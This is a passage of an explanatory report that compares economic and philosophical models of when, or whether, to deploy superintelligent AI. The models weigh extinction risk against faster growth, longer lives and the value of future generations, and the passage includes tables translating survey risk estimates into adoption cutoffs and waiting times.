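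Binder also describes how sharing safety research could backfire. A government that fears for its own survival might face a 1% annual hazard, and would then launch at any risk below 8.7%. Suppose its system has a 12% risk of killing everyone, and other researchers publish a technique that cuts this to 6%. The government would now launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk is below 1%. Publishing the technique can therefore raise the total risk if the government would otherwise have waited long enough.

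### Views between the two

Few people care only about those now alive or only about humanity's survival. A planner could add the life expectancy of existing people to a separate value for humanity's future. The next table combines Bostrom's and Binder's formulas in this way, with a starting risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1%.

| Value of humanity's future, relative to 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive | Best wait |
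|---|---|
| Zero | 8 months |
| One-third as much | 3 years |
| Equal | 7 years |
| 10 times as much | 21 years |
| 100 times as much | 28 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts | 29 years |

A planner who gives all future generations combined no more weight than the people alive today would still wait about ten times as long as Bostrom's formula implies. In Jones's 2025 model, counting even one future generation also raises the best safety budget.

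### How much delay is a safer future worth?

Philosophers who give the future a weight of far more than 100 often rely on an argument by Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. It has three premises:

- The part of the universe that humanity could reach has room for an enormous number of good lives. Bostrom estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars. With 10 billion people around each, every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.
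- Creating more good lives makes the world better, roughly in proportion to their number, and lives in the distant future count as much as lives today.
- Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades.

Adding the third premise makes reducing extinction risk more important than speed, even though the first two alone seem to favor the fastest possible progress. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of it, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

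The 10-million-year figure leaves out the risk of other disasters during the delay. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk of 10%, lowering the launch risk by one point justifies a delay of only about 11 years. Beyond that, the added risk from other disasters outweighs the gain. The figure measures how little the future loses by starting late, but it doesn't establish how long a pause should last.

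The premise about creating good lives is the easiest to reject. On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having existed, so an empty galaxy is not a loss. Accepting the premise also has severe consequences for people alive now. If nothing else threatened humanity, a ten-year delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced extinction risk by just over one in 100 million. That reduction would save about 80 people now alive, in expectation. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during the delay, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them.

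Bostrom recognised in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should care more about speed, because existing people benefit from new technology only if it arrives before they die. Such a person would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom's 2026 paper quantifies that tradeoff.

### Does reaching the future sooner make it better?

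The philosopher Toby Ord questions whether future generations would gain even a small benefit from getting better technology sooner. He does so in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought.

Ord imagines moving all progress forward by a year. Whether this helps depends on what eventually ends humanity. Suppose life gets better over five periods, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and then humanity ends, for a total of 15. Now suppose progress moves forward by one period. If an outside event such as the death of the sun sets the end date, humanity still gets five periods, now worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the total rises to 20. If progress itself leads to the fatal event, perhaps by producing a weapon that anyone can build, the end also comes one period sooner. Humanity then gets only 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14.

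A supporter of faster progress can reply that the possible gain in this example is five times the possible loss. Moving progress forward is therefore worthwhile if the chance that an outside event sets the end date is more than one in six. The better the final years are compared with today, the smaller that chance needs to be.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about state risk raises a different problem for Ord, because it implies that faster progress can lengthen the future. Ord accepts that this is possible, but points out that natural extinction risks are small and that progress seems to have introduced larger ones. He also distinguishes advancing all progress from advancing some kinds relative to others. Faster progress in safety may not be harmful even if faster progress in general is.

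### If the danger never ends

Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes that humanity, once past its present dangers, has a very long future. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) examines what happens if it doesn't. In its simplest model, every century has the same value v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction R in each one. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − R)/R.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 if the risk is 0.1% a century.

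If people can reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, the benefit is f × v, whatever the value of R. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, and eliminating it is worth only one century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. A higher risk puts more lives at stake this century but also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects cancel.

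The result changes if later centuries are much better than this one, but high risk still reduces the value of prevention. If a century's value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 495 times the value of the present century when the risk is 2% a century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%.

A person can believe in both high risk today and an enormous future only if they also believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", when the danger is high but will soon fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (One passage in the paper gives 160, but its formula and table give 16.) The value falls to 2.8 centuries if the perilous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts 50.

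Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, for example, but Ord puts total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, with only 1 in 10,000 from natural causes. An engineered disease or a hostile superintelligence could probably reach a nearby colony.

A reply titled *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that risk will never fall to almost nothing. Thorstad's own numbers support this. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries. If the risk instead falls to 0.01% a century after two centuries, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. Someone who gives that fall a 1% chance should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as in the simple model.

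The disagreement is especially important for AI because a successful superintelligence might end the time of perils. Thorstad sets that possibility aside, and Binder assumes it. If superintelligence left humanity facing a 20% risk every century, the expected future would last about 450 years. With a constant population and Bostrom's low death rate, people alive at the launch could expect to live through about 340 of those years. Counting everyone born later would add only about a third to what is at stake, which puts this case near the three-year wait in the table of mixed views. A long pause for the sake of future generations therefore makes most sense to someone who expects the centuries after a successful launch to be fairly safe.

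### How far can present lives justify caution?

People who reject Bostrom's 2003 argument may still have good reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill everyone alive. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that governments should rely mainly on this reason. They say that the argument from future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, which a democratic government can't adopt as policy. Governments can instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

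Even without counting future generations, Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per person, which shows how strong this case is.

A critic could object that a democratic government needn't ignore future generations, because citizens already care about what happens after their deaths, as public spending on climate change and nuclear waste suggests. Shulman and Thornley allow for this by adding what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of others, including people not yet born. That amount depends on how much citizens care, rather than on how many people might one day exist.

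The argument faces a more serious difficulty when the precaution is a pause. Safety spending reduces people's consumption, but if a technology could greatly extend life, some people would die because it was delayed. Suppose the launch risk is 10% and a delay would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth waiting about 17 days in Bostrom's basic model and about 13 months in Binder's model with a 0.1% background hazard. Present lives alone can therefore justify a large safety budget but very little delay, unless AI is unlikely to extend life by much. If success would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, existing people should accept a delay of about two months for the same reduction.

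### Is a 10% chance of extinction as bad as losing 10% of people?

Jones treats these two outcomes as equally bad because each gives any one person a 10% chance of dying, but many people disagree. *High risk, low reward* opens with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, although it kills only another 1% of humanity, because survivors of the first could rebuild.

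The same reasoning applies to a loss of 10% of the population. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would recover in about ten and a half years, and the world would lose about half a year's worth of life for its whole population. If humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years at a constant population, the expected loss from a 10% chance of extinction is 100 years' worth, almost 200 times as much.

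Jones's second model also counts future people, but in it the death of 10% of people is still as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. Births in the model depend on the number of people alive, so the deaths leave the population 10% smaller forever than it would have been. Future generations therefore lose as much on average as they do from the chance of extinction. This result depends on the survivors never making up the loss.

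If births adjusted so that the population returned to its previous path, the symmetry would no longer hold. Neither would Jones's high cutoffs for longer life, which require longer lives to make the population larger. The low cutoffs for growth alone would not change, because they don't depend on how the model values partial losses of life.

The symmetry is easier to defend on a person-affecting view, because each existing person faces the same 10% risk of death either way. But people also care about things other than their own survival, and those concerns can favor either option. If 10% of people were certain to die, almost everyone would grieve, whereas a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance that nobody dies. Someone who most wants to avoid bereavement might therefore prefer the chance of extinction, while someone who wants their children, culture or life's work to outlast them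 would have a strong reason to prefer the certain loss.

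## Check the growth and risk numbers put in

A growth-versus-risk model needs one number for how much AI would speed up the economy and another for how likely AI is to kill everyone, regardless of whose welfare the model counts. Economists can compare the growth number with history and other forecasts, but they have little besides opinion surveys to compare the risk number with.

### Where the 10% comes from

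In 2023, Jones chose a growth rate of 10% a year, five times the US average over the past 150 years, to give AI "the benefit of the doubt". In the kind of growth theory he uses, that rate would require the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times as fast as it does now.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year. At Jones's 10%, people would be about 4.5 times as rich after 15 years, 20 times after 30, and 22,000 times after a century.

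In the later *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones is more cautious about timing and argues that "weak links" will probably slow any acceleration. Most production needs many different tasks, and the tasks that machines can't yet do limit the value of the ones they can. For example, economists today have about 100 million times the computing power they had in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute.

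The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily the economy can replace one task with more of another. Suppose AI makes tasks that account for a share s of all costs free and unlimited. If σ is below 1, total output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so free software would raise output by about 2%. Replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs, would double output. But *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reports another calculation by Jones in which replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by only 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Spread over 20 years, a doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, while a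 19% gain adds less than one.

In both results, half the inputs remain unautomated. If AI eventually automates almost all the weak links, Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% a year, and in some models 10%. So his 2023 figure is still possible in his later framework, but only after automation has spread much further.

Jones disclosed in the journal article that Anthropic contacted him about a job after he had finished writing the article. He took leave from Stanford and became a paid Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026. His 2023 models predate the job, but the growth scenarios he helped write for the Anthropic Institute appeared after he started.

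### Growth estimates in 2026

Those scenarios appear in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). They cover the years to 2030 and differ in how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it raises productivity.

| Scenario | GDP growth in 2030 | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.0% | n/a |
| Modest | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
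| Substantial | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 32.4% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI can help with half of all work by 2030 and firms use it for 60% of that, so it is involved in about 30% of all work. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out catastrophic risks and advances in robotics.

The 15.4% is growth in a single year. GDP in that scenario grows an average of 6.9% a year from 2024 to 2030, and nothing in the paper implies that 15% growth would continue. Most of the gain comes from automating existing cognitive work, which can happen only once. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, although Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because they omit some ways better AI speeds up further research.

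Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but argue that double-digit growth also requires several other things to go right:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap, instead of on personal services or scarce physical goods.
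- Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks mustn't destroy much of the value.
- AI has to automate research and make technology itself advance explosively.

They have bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Their argument concerns the near future, not the economy of 2080 or 2100. A model like Jones's, which adds up welfare over all future years, could therefore use a higher growth rate without contradicting them if that rate starts later.

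Other estimates vary widely. The economist Tom Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), lists estimates of AI's addition to growth ranging from 0.1–0.6% to 18%. In a model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario assumes that roughly the same share of work involves AI.

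According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to US growth in the late 1990s. The article compares the extreme scenario with the pace of growth that transformed China over 25 years. China started out poor and could adopt existing technologies from elsewhere, so its growth is weak evidence that a rich country could grow as fast.

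### How much the growth rate changes the cutoff

The next table varies the growth rate in Jones's second model and keeps his other settings. The log column uses exact log utility, so it shows 36% for 10% growth instead of the 35% Jones gets with γ = 1.01 over consumption.

| Growth with AI | Cutoff, log utility | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 2 and halved death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
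| 5% | 18% | 3.2% | 28.0% |
| 10% | 36% | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 15% | 48% | 5.6% | 29.4% |
| Infinite consumption | 100% | 7.1% | 30.4% |

With log utility, the assumed growth rate can justify almost any recommendation. Someone who puts the one-time risk at 30% would reject an AI that brings 4% growth and adopt one that brings 10%. With γ = 2, the growth rate changes the recommendation only for risks between about 2.5% and 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, that range becomes 27.5% to 30.4%.

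These cutoffs assume that the faster growth lasts forever. If AI instead brings ten years of 10% growth and then growth returns to 2%, the cutoff with γ = 2 falls only from 4.9% to 3.5%, because most of the benefit comes before people get close to the utility ceiling. With log utility, the cutoff falls from 36% to about 9%.

A single jump in income justifies even less risk. In the extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030. If AI raised consumption by that much at once and growth then stayed at 2%, the cutoff would be 1.9% with γ = 2 and 3.9% with log utility. Using that scenario's 15.4% as a permanent growth rate in Jones's formula would give a cutoff of about 49% with log utility, so an auditor needs to check how long a forecast growth rate is meant to last.

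Jones's first model is much more sensitive to growth, whatever the value of γ. In this model, society should start using the AI only if growth is more than six times the annual hazard, or above 6% at a 1% hazard. At that hazard, halving growth from 10% to 5% therefore cuts the best period of use under log utility from 40 years to zero. With growth of 4–5%, the hazard would have to be below about 0.7–0.8% a year to justify starting.

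### GDP is not everyone's income

The formulas use consumption per person, but most forecasts are for GDP. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5% lower than without AI, and other wages 34% higher. People who live on a cognitive wage and own no capital would get poorer, so in Jones's framework they would have no financial reason to accept any risk of extinction. A government could share the gains more widely, but the cutoff for the average person is calculated as if it had already done so.

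GDP can also understate the benefits, as Moll and Imas acknowledge. According to the Bennett School article, most economic studies of AI estimate how much it could raise productivity, and few examine what the extra productivity would be for. Trammell points out that new products could raise the ceiling on utility. A growth rate alone wouldn't measure the value of such products.

The Conversable Economist post suggests that better health could turn out to matter more for well-being than faster growth. But Jones assumes that the death rate halves, and the growth forecasts don't test that assumption. It raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%, yet it has less evidence behind it than the growth rate, which barely affects the cutoff once longer life is included.

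### The danger may arrive before the growth

In 2023, Jones argued that the AI most likely to make people rich is also the most likely to be dangerous. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026, working-paper version) separates the two, because weak links delay the benefits but "may actually speed up the risks". Growth requires automating nearly every link, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Slow growth is therefore not evidence that the danger is small, since someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

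The order matters for the cutoffs. Suppose society takes the whole risk at adoption, but the benefits begin 20 years later.

| Benefits of AI | Cutoff if they start at once | Cutoff if they start after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, log utility | 36% | 28% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 10% growth and halved death rate, γ = 2 | 29% | 21% |

With γ = 2, the delay halves the cutoff when AI only raises growth, because ordinary growth leaves less for AI to add. The delay lowers the cutoff by a smaller proportion when AI also lengthens life.

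### Where the risk numbers come from

Jones made up the 1% and 2% annual hazards in his first model. The central assumption in his 2025 paper on safety spending is a one-time risk of 1% over about a decade. A hazard of 1% a year would add up to 9.5% over the same period, so the later paper assumes roughly a tenth of the risk. Jones describes his range of 0–2% as relatively conservative, and it is well below the medians of 5% and 10% in the survey of AI researchers he cites.

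That survey, run in 2023 and published in 2024, covered 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. For a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, the mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* describes those results as "coming soon".

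Newer figures come from very different groups. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range. The paper on that event attributes the gap between the audience and AI researchers partly to self-selection, since people who worry about AI are more likely to attend. The audience also answered a slightly different question.

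*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the researchers' question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. But language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which discuss these same estimates, so their agreement is poor evidence that 10% is correct.

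The table treats each figure as a one-time risk and compares it with Jones's cutoffs for γ = 2 and 10% growth.

| Estimate | Risk | Adopt for growth alone? (cutoff 4.9%) | Adopt if the death rate also halves? (cutoff 29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI's share by 2100 | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | No, narrowly | Yes |
| Language models, median | 10% | No | Yes |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | No | Yes |
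| Harvard audience, median | About 50% | No | No |

Most of these estimates lie between the two cutoffs. For someone who accepts the estimates, whether AI will lengthen life matters more than whether the risk is 5% or 16%.

The researchers' median risk estimate is too close to the 4.9% cutoff to settle the choice when growth is AI's only benefit. Assuming that AI brings 11% growth instead of 10% would raise the cutoff to 5.1% and reverse the recommendation. The recommendation based on the Metaculus figure is similarly sensitive to the growth forecast. At a 3% risk, society should reject an AI that brings 4% growth but adopt one that brings 5%.

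### What the survey answers measure

The median and the mean can lead to different decisions. In Jones's formula, expected welfare falls in direct proportion to the risk. A planner who trusted every researcher equally should therefore use the mean of their probabilities, 16.2%, even though more than half of them gave a lower number. The median is less affected by a few extreme answers, but it doesn't reflect how large they are.

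An average risk estimate can hide deep disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists well-known figures' estimates, which range from under 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. According to Growiec and Prettner, the same work identifies two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control. Lack of exposure might explain some of the low estimates, but people who already expect danger are more likely to study AI safety, so their familiarity with it doesn't make their high estimates accurate.

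The survey questions also cover permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, while Jones's δ is the probability that everyone dies. If half of the researchers' 5% were disempowerment without extinction, the figure to compare with his cutoff would be 2.5%, and an AI that brought 10% growth would be worth adopting. But this comparison treats disempowerment as harmless, which few respondents probably intended.

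Another adjustment raises the risk estimate, because survey answers include the chance that nobody builds a dangerous AI, while the model uses the risk if society adopts one. If Metaculus forecasters thought there was only a 50% chance of such an AI by 2100, their 3% would imply a 6% risk from adopting it, which is above the cutoff for growth alone.

### The same 10% can mean two different hazards

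To use a survey answer in a model with an annual hazard, the modeller has to decide how the risk is spread over time. A total risk of 10% equals a hazard of 1.05% a year if it is spread evenly over ten years, and 0.105% a year if it is spread evenly over a century. The next table shows the results of Jones's first model for both hazards, with γ = 2.

| Period over which the 10% risk falls | Annual hazard | Best period of use, 10% growth | Best period of use, 5% growth |
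|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.05% | 4 years | None |
| 100 years | 0.105% | 26 years | 39 years |

With 5% growth, the same survey answer can therefore imply never using the AI or using it for almost 40 years. At the lower hazard, slower growth lengthens the period of use because people take longer to become so wealthy that further growth is no longer worth the danger.

The version of the researchers' question with a 100-year limit has the same problem. Its mean answer of 14.4% is equivalent to about 0.16% a year if the danger is constant over the century, but about 1.6% a year if it is confined to a single decade. The higher rate is just below the 1.67% at which society should never start using an AI that brings 10% growth. The version with a median of 5% sets no time limit, so a modeller has to choose a period to convert that figure into an annual hazard.

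## Move assumptions from one model to another

Swapping assumptions between two models helps show why they disagree. If Bostrom's formula gives nearly the same answer as Jones's once both use the same death rates, the death rates caused the gap. The calculations in this section combine published formulas and values in new ways.

### From 97% to 4.9%

Bostrom's launch-or-never cutoff is 97%, while Jones's cutoff is 4.9% for 10% growth with γ = 2. Using Jones's death rates of 1% and 0.5% in Bostrom's rule, 1 − m1/m0, lowers Bostrom's cutoff to 1 − 0.5/1, or 50%. Each later row of the table replaces one more assumption and keeps the earlier changes, until only Jones's model is left.

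| Change | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| None (Bostrom's simplest model) | 97.1% |
| Death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% | 50.0% |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 25.0% |
| Utility from consumption with γ = 2, and 2% growth with or without AI | 25.8% |
| AI raises growth to 10% | 29.0% |
| AI no longer lengthens life | 4.9% |

The cutoff falls by 92 points in total. Smaller gains in life expectancy, introduced in the first and last changes, lower it by 71 points, and discounting lowers it by 25. Faster growth and the switch to consumption together raise it by four. The split depends somewhat on the order of the changes, and discounting would account for 28 points instead of 25 if it came first.

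The exchange also works in the other direction. Suppose AI lowers the death rate from 1/40 to 1/1,400, as Bostrom assumes, but doesn't affect growth. Jones's formula adds 1% to each death rate, so with γ = 2 and 2% growth:

- Welfare without AI is 7/0.035 − 1/0.055 = 181.8.
- Welfare with AI is 7/0.010714 − 1/0.030714 = 620.8.
- The cutoff is 1 − 181.8/620.8, or 71%.

Bostrom's rule gives 69% with the same discounting. At a 3% discount rate, the two formulas give 45% and 44%. So their results are nearly the same when they use the same death rates and discount rate, although one values consumption and the other only counts years.

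### The same exchange for launch dates

In Bostrom's basic launch-date model, with risk falling by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk is below 18.6%. Using Jones's death rates in the same model lowers the threshold to (0.01 − 0.005)/(0.01 + 0.105), or 4.3%.

| Risk today | Best wait, Bostrom's death rates | Best wait, Jones's death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 1.4 years |
| 10% | None | 7.9 years |
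| 16.2% | None | 12.5 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 14.5 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 23.2 years |

The first three rows correspond to the AI researchers' median, the language models' median and the researchers' mean. For all three, the recommendation changes from launching now to waiting. Fewer people die during the wait, and those who survive a successful launch gain 100 years of life instead of 1,360.

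Jones's second model can also include Bostrom's option to wait. Suppose AI halves the death rate, the risk is 10% and γ is 2. Adopting AI today is better than never adopting it, because the risk is below the cutoff of at least 25.8%. But if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait 8.6 years when AI doesn't affect growth, or 6.5 years when it raises growth to 10%. With the same death rates and 1% discounting, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 8.7 years, so the two models nearly agree on timing as well.

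### Add a danger that AI would remove

Jones's second model has no risk of extinction without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put today's hazard at 0.1% a year. Suppose successful AI would remove all of it. In the formula, the hazard adds 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate on the path without AI. With γ = 2, welfare on that path falls from 325 to

7/0.021 − 1/0.041 = 308.9.

Welfare with AI and 10% growth stays at 341.7, so the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 1 − 308.9/341.7, or 9.6%. This reverses the recommendation for someone who accepts the researchers' median risk of 5%.

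The increase depends on AI removing the danger. If AI removes only half of it, the cutoff is 7.3%. If the danger stays the same with or without AI, the cutoff is 5.0%, almost what it was without any danger. The increase also depends on the size of the danger, since natural risks alone, at less than 1 in 870,000 a year, would leave the cutoff at 4.9%.

The background hazard also changes the effect of caring more about the future. The next table uses Jones's two published settings for the discount rate after births, with γ = 2, 10% growth and no change in the death rate.

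| Discount rate after births | Cutoff with no other danger | Cutoff if AI removes a 0.1% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| −0.45% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

Giving the future more weight halves the cutoff if there is no other danger. If there is another danger that AI would remove, the same change nearly doubles the cutoff, because a small yearly danger threatens a large part of a long future. Adding such a danger and giving the future more weight would together, but not separately, justify adopting AI at the researchers' mean risk of 16.2%, even without any gain in life expectancy.

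The same hazard has a larger proportional effect on Growiec and Prettner's result. With their growth rates, discount rate and γ of 1.5, adding a 0.1% hazard that AI removes raises the largest acceptable one-time risk from 0.28% to 3.5%. A planner who put the risk at 3%, the figure derived from Metaculus forecasts, would then develop the AI instead of rejecting it.

### Exchange the value of a year of life

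Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the value of a year of life today at about 4 years of consumption. Jones uses 6, and Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs imply roughly 430. The table applies all three values to Jones's second model, with γ = 1.5 because the 4 and the 430 both come from models with that curvature.

| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, 10% growth and halved death rate |
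|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| 6 | 10.3% | 33.7% |
| 430 | 0.18% | 25.2% |

Raising the value placed on life from 6 to 430 divides the cutoff by almost 60 if AI brings only growth, but lowers it by only a quarter if AI also halves the death rate. The drop is smaller in the second case because people who value life so highly gain little from extra consumption but value extra years as much as the years they risk losing.

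Growiec and Prettner's very low cutoff therefore also depends on leaving out longer life. Suppose that halving the death rate lowers their 3% discount rate by half a percentage point, as it would in Jones's formula. The cutoff then rises from 0.28% to about 17%, even with their own value for a year of life. Replacing that value with Jones's has almost the same effect, raising the cutoff to 16%.

### Where the translation is imperfect

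Jones's 1% is the discount rate minus the birth rate, whereas Bostrom counts only existing people and so has no births. The 71% above is correct for existing people if they discount their own future at 1% a year. But if the birth rate were also 1% a year, Jones's 1% would imply a discount rate of 2%, and dropping births, as a person-affecting view requires, would lower the cutoff from 71% to 55%.

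For a planner who counts future people, the high cutoff depends on a larger population. If births per person stay fixed, Bostrom's death rates raise annual population growth by 2.4 percentage points, so the population after a century is about 11 times what it would otherwise be.

The two versions of γ aren't interchangeable. Using Bostrom's 0.26, which applies to years of life, as the curvature over consumption in Jones's formula makes welfare under 10% growth infinite, so any risk short of certain extinction looks acceptable. The opposite mistake, using a γ of 2 in Bostrom's utility function for years of life, gives immediate death a value of minus infinity, so an immediate launch is unacceptable at any risk above zero.

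For a person deciding about their own life, a valid way to combine the models is to calculate lifetime welfare with Jones's formula and then apply Bostrom's curvature to the total. This puts an exponent of 0.74 on the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with AI. The 71% cutoff falls to 60%, and Jones's 29% cutoff for faster growth and a halved death rate falls to 22%.

Assumptions about quality of life are easier to move between models. In some versions of his model, Bostrom assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today. With γ = 2 over consumption, Jones gives today's life a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so wealth can make life at most 17% better. Wealth could double the quality of life only if γ were below about 1.17.

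In Bostrom's version with 3% discounting and no curvature over years of life, the launch-or-never cutoff falls from 72% to 52% if life becomes 17% better instead of twice as good. If risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 13 months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait lengthens from 6.7 to 9.8 years. Bostrom could reply that much of the improvement would come from restored health and other things that money can't buy today. He would then need evidence about those benefits to justify the factor of two, because forecasts of economic growth can't support it.

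### Which assumptions interact

The next table shows the cutoff in Jones's second model for different combinations of curvature, growth and death rates. The first number in each cell is the cutoff if growth stays at 2%, and the second is the cutoff if AI raises growth to 10%.

| Effect of AI on the yearly death rate | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 1% | 0%, 36% | 0%, 4.9% | 0%, 1.9% |
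| From 1% to 0.5% | 28%, 59% | 25.8%, 29.0% | 25.4%, 26.5% |
| From 2.5% to 0.07% | 74%, 87% | 70.7%, 71.8% | 70.0%, 70.4% |

Growth matters little when utility is bounded and lives get longer. With γ = 2 and Bostrom's death rates, raising growth from 2% to 10% adds about one point. With log utility it adds 12 points, because people have more years to benefit from growth and their utility keeps rising with income.

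Curvature also matters less as the gain in life expectancy grows, although the choice between log and bounded utility always makes some difference. With 10% growth, the log cutoff is more than seven times the γ = 2 cutoff if AI doesn't change death rates, twice as high if AI halves them, and about a fifth higher with Bostrom's rates. The difference between γ = 2 and γ = 3 nearly disappears.

For risks between 5% and 16%, the researchers' median and mean, the curvature γ can reverse the recommendation only in the first row. If AI halves the death rate, and so doubles life expectancy, every cutoff in the table is above that range. Someone who accepts those estimates and expects that gain can therefore choose between adopting and never adopting without settling the value of γ.

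### The same change can have opposite effects

Higher risk aversion over consumption (γ) makes Jones's models more cautious about AI, but it makes continued growth safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. With their other simulation values unchanged, the hazard eventually halves every 173 years if γ is 1.5, and every 69 years if γ is 3. With log utility (γ = 1), catastrophe is certain at any speed of growth, so their safety argument for growth fails under the same assumption that leads Jones's models to recommend taking the most risk.

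Higher curvature doesn't help in every part of that model. When danger comes from the speed of progress, a brief acceleration lowers total risk only if ζ, the exponent on speed, is below a certain limit. With β = 2, raising γ from 1.5 to 3 lowers that limit from 5 to 2. The limit falls because people with a high γ quickly feel the loss when they cut consumption, so they increase safety spending only slightly in response to the extra danger from an acceleration.

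Longer life makes people more willing to adopt AI, but it also gives them more to lose if an AI that is coming anyway kills them. In Jones's 2025 spending model with consistent units, the first dollar spent on reducing a 1% risk yields survival worth 42 cents. With Bostrom's death rates and 1% discounting, the life at stake is worth about 3.3 times as much, so the first dollar yields survival worth $1.38, and the best budget rises from zero to about 3.6% of GDP a year for a decade. An optimist about life extension can therefore accept more risk than a pessimist and still want to spend more on reducing it.

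### Which assumption decides each model

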